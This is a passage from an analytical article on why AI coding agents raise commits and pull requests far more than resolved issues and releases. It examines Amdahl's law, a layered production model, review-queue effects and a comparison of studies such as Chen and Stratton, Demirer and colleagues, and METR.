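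These ratios combine averages that Chen and Stratton estimated separately, and the estimate for resolved issues is imprecise. If resolved issues rose 27%, near the top of the plausible range, each would have taken only about 7% more pull requests.

### Coding is only part of the work

A developer building the reset button also has to find out what the product manager wants, agree on a design, attend meetings and wait for approval. Amdahl's law gives the effect of faster coding on the whole job. It comes from an argument that the computer scientist Gene Amdahl made in 1967 about the limits of speeding up one part of a computer's work:

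new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/k

Here p is the share of the original time spent on coding, and k is how many times faster coding becomes. If coding takes 30% of the time and becomes twice as fast, total time falls 15%, to 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85 of the original. A developer who spends the saved time on more of the same work finishes about 18% more.

The result depends on how much of the job is coding. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper on managing AI-written code, puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of the development cycle. Atlassian's figure for coding alone was 16%.

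| Share of time spent coding | Time saved if coding is twice as fast | Extra work finished | Extra work finished if coding is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 8% | 9% | 19% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 14% | 33% |
| 30% | 15% | 18% | 43% |
| 35% | 17.5% | 21% | 54% |

In the November results, an hour of coding produced about 86% more lines after firms adopted agents. If coding takes up 30% of the job, that speed-up would lead to about 16% more finished work, close to the 13.7% that Chen and Stratton estimated.

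But the same calculation does not fit the other results. Lines of code rose 44% and review labour 43.4%. If developers had simply built more features of the usual kind, both would have risen by the same 16%, as would pull requests. Amdahl's law can explain why much faster coding leads to a modest rise in finished work, but not why the amount of code rises so much more. That can happen only if each feature takes more code or developers start more work than they finish.

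The law also sets a ceiling, so the explanation can be proved wrong. Faros reported 66.2% more epics per developer in 2026, which is above even the 54% in the table's last row. If AI caused that rise and teams didn't start defining smaller epics, AI must be speeding up a lot of work besides coding.

The shares change as tools improve. O'Reilly describes a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code at Anthropic, who said that verification, code review and security checks now slow her team down, while writing code, writing tests and restructuring old code rarely do. A team like that has already made most of the possible gain from faster coding.

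### Later stages need human effort

Amdahl's law rests on the assumption that an hour saved on coding is just as useful in any other part of the job. Demirer and colleagues assume instead that the human effort available at later stages stays the same. They build on the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 theory that the weakest task in a chain limits the value of all the others.

Their model has six layers: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each layer combines what comes from the layer below with effort at that layer, such as checking, coordinating and making design decisions. If AI multiplies the output of one layer, the output of the next layer grows by this factor:

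G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- G is the growth in the next layer's output, so 1.24 means 24% more.
- A is the growth in the layer where AI helps.
- θ (theta), between 0 and 1, measures how heavily the next layer depends on the layer below. For a very small gain, θ is the fraction that passes through.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily extra output from below can replace human effort.
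- ρ (rho) restates σ in the form the formula needs.

When σ is close to zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions. If every pull request needs one review, extra pull requests add nothing without extra reviews. When σ is above 1, plentiful code can largely make up for scarce reviewers.

Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. Suppose AI raises commits 2.8-fold, their cumulative estimate, and θ is 0.5, a value chosen here only for illustration. The increase after one stage is then (0.5 × 2.8⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3), or about 1.24-fold. The 180% gain in commits becomes a 24% gain after one stage and a gain of about 10% after a second stage with the same values.

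Even unlimited code wouldn't help much more, because as A grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, leaving 0.5 to the power −1/3, or 1.26. The next table shows how much these results depend on the two parameters.

| σ | θ | A 2.8-fold gain becomes | An unlimited gain becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.24-fold | 1.26-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 1.92-fold | 2.15-fold |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.67-fold | unlimited |
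| 2 | 0.5 | 1.79-fold | unlimited |

An elasticity of 0.25 is therefore not enough to calculate how much of a gain at the earlier stages carries through to delivery. It does mean that the gain in delivery has a limit, however good AI becomes at the earlier stages, as long as people remain essential at the later ones.

In the model, AI output on partly automated work is useless until somebody has checked it. The amount of useful output is therefore limited to what the agent produces or what people have time to review, whichever is smaller. If a developer can check three drafts an hour and has two hours, a seventh draft adds nothing. Better AI models ease this limit because cleaner drafts take less time to check, and MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect AI to address the bottlenecks as it improves. Some of the limit may remain, though. Ronacher, a software developer, argues that if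 machines can't be accountable, people have to understand what the machines produce.

The model predicts that, with σ below 1, a gain should shrink most at the first stage after the one where AI helps, and less at later stages. The estimates for autocomplete roughly match this, with a 228% rise in lines of code but only a 51% rise in the number of files. The model also predicts that a tool that works close to the release should add more to final output than an equally powerful tool that works on lines of code. Nobody has yet tested this second prediction directly, but if it holds, a modest improvement in testing or release approval could be worth more than another large improvement in coding.

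The estimate of 0.25 is less certain than the general idea. Demirer and colleagues obtained it by fitting the model to their estimates for successive layers, but their Docker comparison suggests that some of the shrinkage comes from the measures themselves, so the fitted model may exaggerate how strictly human effort limits output. At the last layer, the researchers also interpret the model's final output as the quality of the released software, but the data show only whether a project published a release in a given week.

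They acknowledge that holding effort at later stages fixed is a simplification, because developers will shift time to the stages that need it. If effort at the next stage rose 43%, the 2.8-fold gain in the example would shrink to 1.73-fold rather than 1.24-fold.

Firms in the Harvard study did move effort in this way, but a shortage of reviewers alone doesn't easily explain their results. In the Demirer model, if both inputs to a stage rise by the same percentage, output does too. Review labour rose 43.4% and lines of code rose 44%, so finished work should have risen by about 44%. The top of the plausible range for the increase in resolved issues is only about 27%. So either each draft took more reviewing than before, or some other stage limited output, or the extra code didn't add a proportional amount of functionality.

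### Queues for review

A queue can lengthen much faster than the work coming into it. The simplest standard model, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has one reviewer who takes pull requests in order. They arrive at random moments and take varying amounts of time to review. On average:

time in review = time a reviewer spends on one pull request ÷ (1 − u)

Suppose a reviewer is busy 59% of the time and each pull request takes an hour to review. The average pull request then spends 2.4 hours in review, including the wait. If 23% more pull requests arrive, the reviewer is busy 73% of the time and the average rises to 3.6 hours, an increase of about 49%. Time in review grows faster than the number of pull requests because a busier reviewer has fewer quiet spells in which to clear a backlog.

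This is only an illustration. The 59% figure is chosen to reproduce the August results, in which pull requests rose 23% and review time rose 49%. Nobody has published how busy the reviewers at these firms were.

A longer wait, however, delays work without reducing how much gets finished. In the example, the reviewer still has more than a quarter of the day free and eventually passes every pull request. If the reset button goes live on Thursday instead of Wednesday, the pull requests behind it are delayed too. The team still finishes 23% more each month, matching the increase in what it writes, except for the few extra pull requests in the queue when the month ends.

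Finished work may stay flat because reviewers have no spare time. If they can handle 110 pull requests a month and 123 arrive, the backlog grows by 13 every month until developers stop submitting, give up on old pull requests or persuade someone to approve without reading. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes this case with the Theory of Constraints, Eliyahu Goldratt's management theory, which holds that speeding up any step other than the bottleneck doesn't raise a system's output. Amdahl's law allows some gain because developers can use their saved hours elsewhere, but in Goldratt's case there is none because only certain people can do the review and they have no hours left.

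If reviewers were saturated, review times should keep climbing and merged pull requests should stop rising. An average increase of 49% doesn't show whether review times were still climbing. Merges rose by 39% at the companies in Sarkar's study of Cursor, which counts against saturation there. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) also found that merge and revert rates held steady after adoption, even though the load per reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers in that study may have coped because software took over part of the job, as automated review overtook human review. At the Harvard firms, people still did most of the reviewing.

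Review may also take time away from other work. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), a paper on the reliability and cost of coding agents, cites Google's figure that the author of a change does about 60 minutes of active work between sending it for review and submitting it. At that rate, a developer with four changes a week would spend four hours answering comments and making corrections. If the developer made 23% more changes and each took 49% more of their time, the total would rise to more than seven hours. This assumes that the author's time grows as fast as total review time, which is a guess, but it shows how extra work before the merge could cancel out three hours saved on writing code.

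The November version can also be used to test whether volume alone lengthened reviews. In the simple queue model, a 23% rise in pull requests increases the wait before review by about 84% but doesn't change how long the review takes. At the firms in the Harvard study, the wait and the review time both grew by almost 60%, which suggests that pull requests took more work to review, unless interruptions made the reviews longer.

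### Worse drafts or simply more of them

In Chen and Stratton's model of software production, AI can change both the amount and the quality of the code developers send to review, and either change can create a bottleneck. More code of the same quality takes reviewers more hours in total. Worse code takes them more hours per draft, and some drafts come back a second or third time.

Each pull request that is sent back for changes needs another round of review. In August, the share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes rose from 13% to about 25%. If resubmissions were as likely to be sent back as first attempts, the average pull request would need 1.15 rounds of review before agents and 1.33 after. With 23% more pull requests, the firm would have about 43% more rounds of review to complete.

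Adding these returns to the queue example changes what the 49% means, because reviewers who were originally busy only 34% of the time would now produce the same increase. A firm therefore can't tell from the rise in average review time whether its reviewers were fairly busy and had more to read, or had plenty of time but kept getting drafts back.

The two causes call for different remedies. Extra reviewers can clear a larger volume of good code. If the drafts are worse, extra reviewers would send them back sooner, but the author would still have to fix them. Pipeline Mag quotes Chen and Stratton as saying that relief in this case "would require improvements in the technology itself".

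That is probably too strict, because the quality of a draft also depends on how people use the agent. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* recommends giving agents detailed written specifications to reduce the amount of code and the number of faults in it. Woodruff suggests limiting the size of each change and having developers review their own generated code first. Both measures take developers' time, so they would reduce the gain in coding speed, but a larger share of that gain would reach customers.

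Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate the next five years, according to Woodruff. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. Output in the model therefore depends heavily on how fast review gets, but neither figure is reliable enough to plan by, because the simulation extends trends from a period in which the rise in finished work was barely distinguishable from zero. Woodruff also warns that managers under pressure to speed up review might loosen approval rules, which would shorten recorded review times without helping anyone understand the code faster.

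The evidence on whether drafts got worse is mixed. Reviewers at the firms in the Harvard study spent longer actively reviewing code and requested more changes, which suggests that drafts did get worse. But in the open-source projects that Awan studied, developers' testing improved slightly on all three measures after agents arrived, which would be surprising if developers had become careless. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also found stable merge and revert rates, which are evidence against a general decline unless reviewers or their automated tools had become more lenient.

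Stricter rules for approving AI-written code would affect the data in almost the same way as worse drafts. A firm could distinguish the two by removing any sign of who or what wrote its old and new drafts, then asking the same reviewers to judge them all by one standard. If the new drafts did no worse, the stricter rules would be the more likely cause.

Some drawbacks of coding agents may appear only after code is merged. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. When they later had to extend the program without the agent, most of the early advantage disappeared. At a company, this would slow the next feature, so the gap between code and finished work would widen with time. But developers at work can usually keep using the agent for the extension,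 so the experiment shows the effect of losing the agent more than the effect of having used it.

### What the counts can miss

Part of the gap could come from the measures themselves, even if nothing slowed down.

Agents' longer code for the same function is probably not the main cause of the gap, because pull requests at the Harvard firms grew only about 6% longer. Agents might also spread the same function over more pull requests, for instance by adding tests or tidying nearby code separately. That would fit the 19% rise in pull requests per resolved issue. The extra tests may be useful even though they close no issue.

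Developers are also increasingly splitting their work into smaller, more frequent commits, according to GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025*. This would raise the commit count without any extra code, but commits don't seem to have shrunk on average at the firms in the Harvard study. In August, lines of code rose 30% and commits 20%, so the average commit got slightly bigger.

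**Developers may not enter all their work in Jira.** O'Reilly cites Anthropic's finding that 27% of its engineers' AI-assisted work wouldn't have been done without AI. Suppose a team uses AI for everything, and the other 73% of its work is exactly what it would have done anyway, so it now does 37% more than before. If none of the extra work has a Jira issue, pull requests rise by about 37% and resolved issues don't rise at all, which is enough to account for the whole gap in the November figures.

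The example is extreme, because some of the extra work would be recorded in issues and the 27% figure comes from reports by one AI company's own staff, but it shows that unrecorded work could matter a lot. Some of that work will be valuable, such as a prototype that saves a team from a bad decision. O'Reilly also points out that some of it is work nobody had thought important enough to do, and that it still uses reviewers' time and testing capacity.

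Researchers could check this by measuring the share of pull requests that mention no Jira issue. If that share rose after firms adopted agents, unrecorded work would explain part of the gap. If it didn't, the extra pull requests were for work the firms had planned.

**Bigger or different issues.** If all of the extra pull requests had become useful work, the average resolved issue would have had to grow about 19% to keep that work from showing up in the number of issues resolved. Chen and Stratton checked predicted issue length and found no sign of such growth. Developers could also spend the time they save on harder problems or old code without issues getting longer. In an earlier analysis on Jellyfish's blog, Chen and Stratton tested for this by comparing the share of each worker's monthly tasks in various categories before and after the firm adopted Copilot or Cursor. The preliminary paper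 that Jellyfish announced found no shift towards higher-value work, but its data came from before most firms had much experience with agents.

A delay between writing code and shipping it can make measured output rise more than measured delivery, because a study that stops collecting data in August misses features that customers get in October. This effect is small for ordinary issues. If a study follows a firm for a year after adoption and all work takes a week longer to reach production, only about 2% of the year's output falls outside the data. The extra delay would have to be more than eight weeks to turn a 35.7% rise into a 13.7% rise. Delay is a better explanation for epics, which can take months.

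Firms may also need time to reorganise. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude and heard that the most valuable uses often involved changing roles and workplaces around AI. Companies that buy Claude and agree to be interviewed by its maker are not a neutral sample, and interviews can't show how large the gains from reorganising will be. Economists have seen a similar lag before. In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that the spread of computers had done little for productivity statistics. If slow adjustment is holding back finished work, firms that adopted agents early should show larger gains in their second year than in their first, even without better models.

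### Causes that are hard to tell apart

A shortage of planned work, slow testing or a fixed release schedule would also keep resolved issues flat. Jira and GitHub records could help distinguish these causes from slow review. If product managers can't supply work fast enough, the backlog of unstarted issues should shrink. If review is the limit, that backlog should stay long while open pull requests pile up. If testing or release is the limit, pull requests should merge at a normal rate and then wait, with their issues still open. Chen and Stratton's records cover much of this process, but their published averages show only that review became slower, not whether it was the slowest stage.

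The explanation may also differ between tools. With autocomplete, Demirer and colleagues' estimates shrank mostly before the pull request stage, so review explains the decline less well than inflated line counts and the limited share of time developers spend coding. Review is a more likely cause with agents, which also write much more of what goes into a pull request.

The causes also worsen one another, so it may not be possible to say exactly how much of the gap is due to each. Worse drafts make queues longer, and long queues interrupt reviewers, which slows each review. An outage leads managers to tighten the approval rules, and developers tired of waiting combine several changes into one pull request, which takes longer to read.

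An experiment could help show whether code review limits delivery. A large firm could give agents to all its teams and assign extra review hours to a randomly chosen half. If those teams finished more planned work than the others, review had been limiting delivery. If their pull requests merged sooner but they resolved no more issues, either the limit would be in planning, testing or release, or the extra code would be for work that Jira doesn't record.

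## Where the findings agree and where they conflict

The main studies differ in the tools they cover, the people they follow and the stage at which they stop measuring. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant.

| Study | Tools | Period | Sample | Last stage observed | Main effect | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Autocomplete | May–June 2022 | 95 freelancers | Code passes tests | 55.8% less time | Randomised trial |
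| Cui and colleagues | Autocomplete | Sept 2022 to Dec 2023 | 4,867 developers at three companies | Pull request | 26.1% more pull requests | Randomised trials |
| Paradis and colleagues | Autocomplete and AI editing | June–July 2024 | 96 Google engineers | Code passes tests | 21% less time (n.s.) | Randomised trial |
| METR, first trial | Chat and early interactive agents | Feb–June 2025 | 16 experienced open-source developers | Corrections after review | 19% more time | Randomised by task |
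| METR, second trial | Agents | From Aug 2025 | 57 open-source developers | Completed task | 18% less time (returning developers), 4% less (new ones), both n.s. | Randomised by task, many refusals |
| Sarkar | Cursor's agent | From Nov 2024 | 32 organisations | Merge and later reverts | 39% more merges | Difference-in-differences |
| He and colleagues | Cursor | To Aug 2025 | 806 open-source projects | Merged code | 3% more commits (n.s.), 42% higher complexity | Difference-in-differences |
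| Demirer and colleagues | Autocomplete and both kinds of agent | 2022 and 2025–26 | About 14,000 autocomplete adopters and 121,000 agent adoptions | Release | 180% more commits, 30% more releases | Matched event study |
| Chen and Stratton, August | Agents | Jan 2021 to Mar 2026 | 718 firms | Resolved issue or epic | 20% more commits, finished work n.s. | Difference-in-differences |
| Chen and Stratton, November | Agents | Jan 2021 to Aug 2026 | 655 firms | Resolved issue | 35.7% more pull requests, 13.7% more resolved issues (borderline) | Difference-in-differences |
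| DORA | Mostly chat and autocomplete | June–July 2025 | Nearly 5,000 professionals | Failed deployment | Slightly higher throughput and instability | Survey correlation |
| Faros | Various | 2026 report | 22,000 developers | Incident | 66.2% more epics per developer, 242.7% more incidents per pull request | Correlation in company records |
| Jellyfish | Various | 2025 | Customer companies | Merge | 113% more merged pull requests per engineer | Comparison between companies |

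The randomised trials tracked work no further than the pull request, so the best evidence about cause and effect covers the early stages of production. The evidence on finished work comes from people and firms that chose to adopt AI, rather than being assigned it at random.

### Finished work at firms and releases on GitHub

Chen and Stratton found no measurable rise in finished work in August and ruled out a rise above 12%. Demirer and colleagues found increases above that limit, with 20% more releases with interactive agents and 30% more when autocomplete was included. But code output had also grown much less at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, so there was less additional code that could become finished work.

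One way to compare the two studies is to work out what share of the gain in commits reached releases on GitHub, then apply that share to the firms. Logarithms suit this because percentage gains compound:

ln 1.3 ÷ ln 2.8 = 0.262 ÷ 1.030 ≈ 0.25

About a quarter of the logarithmic gain in commits reached releases. If the same share of the firms' 20% rise in commits reached finished work, the result would be:

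1.2^0.25 ≈ 1.05

That is about 5% more finished work, so a firm that used to resolve 100 issues a month would resolve 105. An increase of that size is well within the range consistent with the August results.

The true share of the coding gain that reaches finished work might be higher for the firms, because a larger proportion of a small gain can pass through. A constant share of the logarithmic gain corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1 in the production model. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25, which means that human effort at the later stages limits a large increase in code more than a small one. With that elasticity, and with θ set to 0.57 so that a 2.8-fold gain in commits becomes a 1.3-fold gain in releases, a 20% rise in commits gives about 10% more finished work. Modelling several stages between commits and releases, all with the same elasticity, gives the same result.

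The next table repeats the calculation for pull requests, which rose 148% on GitHub across all the tools.

| Gain at the firms | Implied finished work, constant share | Implied finished work, elasticity of 0.25 | Estimated finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| August: commits +20% | +5% | +10% | n.s., more than 12% ruled out |
| August: pull requests +23% | +6% | +11% | n.s., more than 12% ruled out |
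| November: pull requests +35.7% | +9% | +15% | +13.7%, borderline significant |

All four August predictions are below the limit, and the November estimate falls between its two predictions. That match is partly luck, because the plausible range is wide, from about zero to 27%. Still, the GitHub results give no reason to expect a bigger gain at the firms than Chen and Stratton found.

This shows that the studies are compatible, but not that a quarter is the right share for software in general. A release may contain one correction or 50 new features, so a team that releases monthly could resolve 40% more Jira issues without publishing any more releases. A hobbyist can also publish three versions in an afternoon without opening an issue.

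The 20% estimate for GitHub releases is also less certain than it appears. The standard errors that Demirer and colleagues report give 95% confidence intervals of roughly a 17% to 41% rise for adopters of Claude Code, an 8% fall to a 9% rise for Codex adopters, and a 15% fall to a 17% rise for adopters of Copilot's interactive agent. The Codex result alone would rule out a gain as large as 12%. The results for releases therefore differ at least as much between groups within the GitHub study as they do between that study and Harvard's.

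The share is even smaller if the Docker comparison correctly measures the effect of busy periods. Subtracting Docker's gains leaves interactive agents with 86% more commits and about 8% more releases. That would imply only about 2% more finished work at the firms, an increase too small for Chen and Stratton to have distinguished from zero.

Timing could also matter. Demirer and colleagues found that releases rose gradually after adoption, while commits jumped. They think this reflects the delay between writing code and shipping it. Their main estimate covers only weeks 21 to 30. If firms have a similar delay, an average that includes their first months with agents will understate the eventual gain.

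### Commits up 20% or 180%

The GitHub figure of 180% covers all three kinds of tool. It drops to about 143% without autocomplete. The firms' 20% figure is for agents alone.

That figure still gives a weekend programmer as much weight as someone who commits code all day. Demirer and colleagues report the gain for each quarter of developers, from least to most active, along with their average commits before adoption. Weighting the gains by those averages reduces the effect of interactive agents from 109% to about 70%, and that of autonomous agents from 34% to about 11%. Together they come to roughly 81%. Even this probably overestimates the growth in total commits, because developers who made few commits before adoption still have a large influence within each quarter. The busiest tenth of developers, as a group, made only 12% more commits.

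The firms' figure includes people who hardly use agents. In an earlier analysis, Chen and Stratton counted a firm as an adopter from the day it began using a business licence for Copilot or Cursor, when most of its engineers might not yet have opened the tool. If people who use agents make a quarter of a firm's commits, and agents raise their output by 81%, the firm's total rises by about 20%. Nobody has published the actual share of commits made by agent users at these firms.

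A firm could also have many more users who each gain less. Copilot's interactive agent raised commits on GitHub by 43%, compared with 199% for Claude Code. If half of a firm's engineers made 43% more commits and the rest made no more than before, the firm's commits would rise by about 21%.

The comparison groups widen the gap between the Harvard and GitHub estimates. Hidden use of agents at firms that have not officially adopted them lowers the Harvard estimate. Anything other than agents that raised activity more in 2025 than in 2024 increases the GitHub estimate.

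The GitHub figure also includes professionals' hobby projects, which can grow much faster than the work they do for an employer.

These differences are large enough to explain the gap even if agents have the same effect on a given user in both settings. Because the differences overlap, it isn't possible to say how much each contributes.

The estimated gain in commits on GitHub may since have gone up. Pipeline Mag describes a study of more than 500,000 developers in which autonomous agents raised commits by 240%, projects by 80% and releases by 30%. The National Bureau of Economic Research abstract gives 180%, 50% and 30%, from Demirer and colleagues' sample of more than 100,000. The abstract is the safer source because AI wrote the Pipeline Mag article. If the larger figure is right, about an eighth of the gain in commits reaches releases, and the prediction for the firms, which assumes the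 same share, falls from 5% to 4%.

### METR's slowdown and the gains in other trials

A 19% increase in time per task means 16% fewer tasks per hour. Demirer and colleagues describe it as a 19% reduction in productivity, which slightly overstates the drop. By the same conversion, the 26% increase in pull requests that Cui and colleagues found would be equivalent to 21% less time for each.

The age of the tools can't explain this difference. METR's developers had newer models than the participants in the earlier trials, so they should have gained more if only the tools mattered. A lack of professional experience among the other participants is not a good explanation either, because Google's participants were full-time engineers, and the senior ones seemed to gain at least as much as the rest.

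Familiarity with the code is a more convincing explanation for the conflicting results. METR's developers often knew things about their projects that the model could not access, whereas the freelancers and Google's engineers worked on code that was new to them, so AI could supply knowledge they lacked.

Familiarity with the code explains the company trials' results less well, because many of Microsoft's developers must have known their own code. The choice of measure may matter more in those trials, since developers can raise a count of pull requests by splitting up their work, which METR's design prevented.

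METR's developers were about as active as the average agent adopter in the GitHub study, averaging 1,500 commits over five years, or about six a week. Among the more active half of those adopters, interactive agents raised commits by 62% to 79%. A developer could make more commits and still take longer over each task if AI led them to write more code than the task needed. METR's trial gives some hint of this, since its developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI.

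Newer tools are a better explanation for the change in METR's own results. The developers who returned for the second trial took 18% less time with AI. The change is a little over two standard errors, by a rough calculation from the two confidence intervals, so chance alone is unlikely to have caused it. But METR had also cut the pay, and it thinks the absence of some developers and tasks made the time saving look too small.

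Cursor usage shows a similar pattern. Demirer and colleagues cite a study by Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, who found that developers sent 44% more messages to Cursor's agent each week after Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. Most of the increase was in more complex tasks. This suggests that developers were trusting agents with harder work, though it doesn't prove that they finished more.

No trial has separated the effect of developers' familiarity with a project from the effect of the AI tool's age. Researchers could do so by giving the same developers tasks in their own project and in a comparable one they had never seen, and randomly assigning which tasks allowed AI and which model was available.

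### Large vendor gains and small delivery effects

Vendors mostly publish counts from an earlier stage of development than the last one Chen and Stratton measure. Even if Jellyfish's 113% gain in merged pull requests were entirely due to AI, the calculation used for the firms would imply only 24% to 28% more finished work. A company could therefore report a large gain in pull requests accurately even if the gain in work delivered to customers was much smaller.

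Measures of earlier stages of work tend to show larger increases. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role 13 times as many. An agent can use thousands of tokens on a draft that someone then throws away, so token counts are a weaker guide to finished work than lines of merged code. More than 10% of Codex users also ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, which increases token use but doesn't necessarily increase finished work to the same degree.

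Counting pull requests can also mislead when their size changes, as it did in Jellyfish's results for AI code review. Ng reports in *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* that throughput was still about double nine months later. But pull requests by users of the tool were 82% smaller than those by non-users. If the two averages can be combined, someone who merged twice as many pull requests merged only about 36% as much code (2 × 0.18). The tool may have encouraged people to divide their work into smaller pieces, which helps reviewers but doesn't double output.

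Ng also reports 39% fewer requests for changes and 20% fewer bugs per developer. Chen and Stratton found more requests for changes after firms adopted agents. The size of the changes may explain part of the difference, since a reviewer has less to object to in a small change. The people who took up AI review may also have been more careful to begin with.

Platform-wide totals grow even faster. According to EconoTimes, GitHub recorded 1.3 billion merged pull requests in the year to 30 September 2026. The figures for agents' drafts imply that developers and agents opened about 108 million pull requests in March and up to 275 million in September. But this growth includes new users, experiments and unmerged requests, so it doesn't measure how much more a developer does with an agent.

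The firms' modest gains and the vendors' large ones can therefore both be accurate. However, Jellyfish's data do not support its promise that full adoption will double a company's pull requests.

### Where the results agree

Almost every study that followed people or firms as they adopted agents found an increase in code, at least at first. The size of the increase varies widely, but the firms' results are fairly typical. The 180% found by Demirer and colleagues stands out. They cite a review by Fruits and Stout that puts most effects of AI on individual tasks, including work other than programming, between 15% and 50%, and they put other studies of coding agents at 35% to 40%.

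Most of the studies that measured more than one stage of development also found smaller gains closer to delivery. Commits rose more than releases on GitHub. Pull requests rose more than resolved issues at the Harvard study's firms, and more than completed tasks in Faros' 2025 data. CircleCI's figures for feature and main branches show a similar pattern but are less directly comparable.

This agreement is impressive because the data come from public projects, private companies and different vendors. It is weaker evidence than the same result from several trials would be, because in all these studies people or firms chose when to adopt, and a busy period can inflate early measures more than later ones. The Docker comparison showed some shrinkage even without AI, though much less between commits and releases than with agents.

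Review work also grows. Song and colleagues found longer waits and more comments with autocomplete, and Chen and Stratton found a larger effect with agents. Faros' records and Atlassian's survey show more review as well. A team that opens more pull requests has more to check, even where each one takes no longer than before.

Effects also seem to grow as models improve. Commits by early Claude Code users rose after Opus 4.5, METR's returning developers went from working slower with AI to apparently working faster, and the Harvard estimates rose with five more months of data. The three comparisons agree, though each has another possible explanation, such as a change in the sample.

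### Conflicts that remain

Differences in study design are enough to explain the gap between 20% and 180% more commits, and given those differences, the findings on issues at the firms and releases on GitHub don't clearly contradict each other. Design also explains much of the gap between vendors' figures and measured delivery. The slowdown METR found is only partly explained, because the evidence that familiarity accounts for it comes from comparing trials that differed in many other ways.

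The findings on review speed conflict. Chen and Stratton found slower reviews at firms, while Awan found faster ones in open-source projects. Nobody has tested whether company approval rules explain the difference. Researchers could do so by comparing open-source projects that require approval before every merge with those that don't.

Awan also looked for automation complacency, the tendency to make less effort when a machine seems reliable, and found no evidence of it. Developers' coding effort stayed stable after agents arrived, which is hard to reconcile with a doubling of commits. However, Demirer and colleagues followed people who took up an agent themselves, while Awan followed developers in projects where agents had begun to contribute, some of whom may never have used one.

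Researchers also disagree about the quality of agents' code. Reviewers at the firms asked for changes nearly twice as often, yet Sarkar found no significant change in reverts, and Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that merged code from agents introduced bugs no more often than people's. Strict reviewers could have caught the faults before the code was merged, but that wouldn't explain why Faros found more than three times as many incidents per pull request. Pipeline Mag reports Spotify's argument that a flat rework rate shows agents' pull requests are no riskier, but objects that the rework rate doesn't measure how well reviewers understood the code they approved.

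Faros' 66.2% rise in epics per developer also conflicts with the August version of the Harvard study, which found no significant rise. Comparing heavy and light users could exaggerate the gain, and firm-wide averages could dilute it. But under the calculation used for the firms, pull requests would have to rise nearly sixfold to produce 66% more finished work at a constant share. With an elasticity of 0.25, no increase in pull requests would be enough. Like the ceiling from Amdahl's law, this suggests that either agents help with much more than coding or epics have become smaller.

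How long the gains last is also uncertain. The boost from Cursor faded within two months in the projects He and colleagues studied, while individual developers on GitHub kept large gains for much longer. To find out whether the boost faded because developers moved on to other projects, researchers would have to follow the same people across all their work, including private code.

The cause of the shrinking gains is unsettled. Pipeline Mag argues that company approval rules alone are harder to blame because gains also shrank on GitHub. That is fair, since a hobbyist with a public project has no manager to impose new rules after an outage. But much of the shrinkage on GitHub happened before anyone opened a pull request, so it may have a different cause from the delays in company review.
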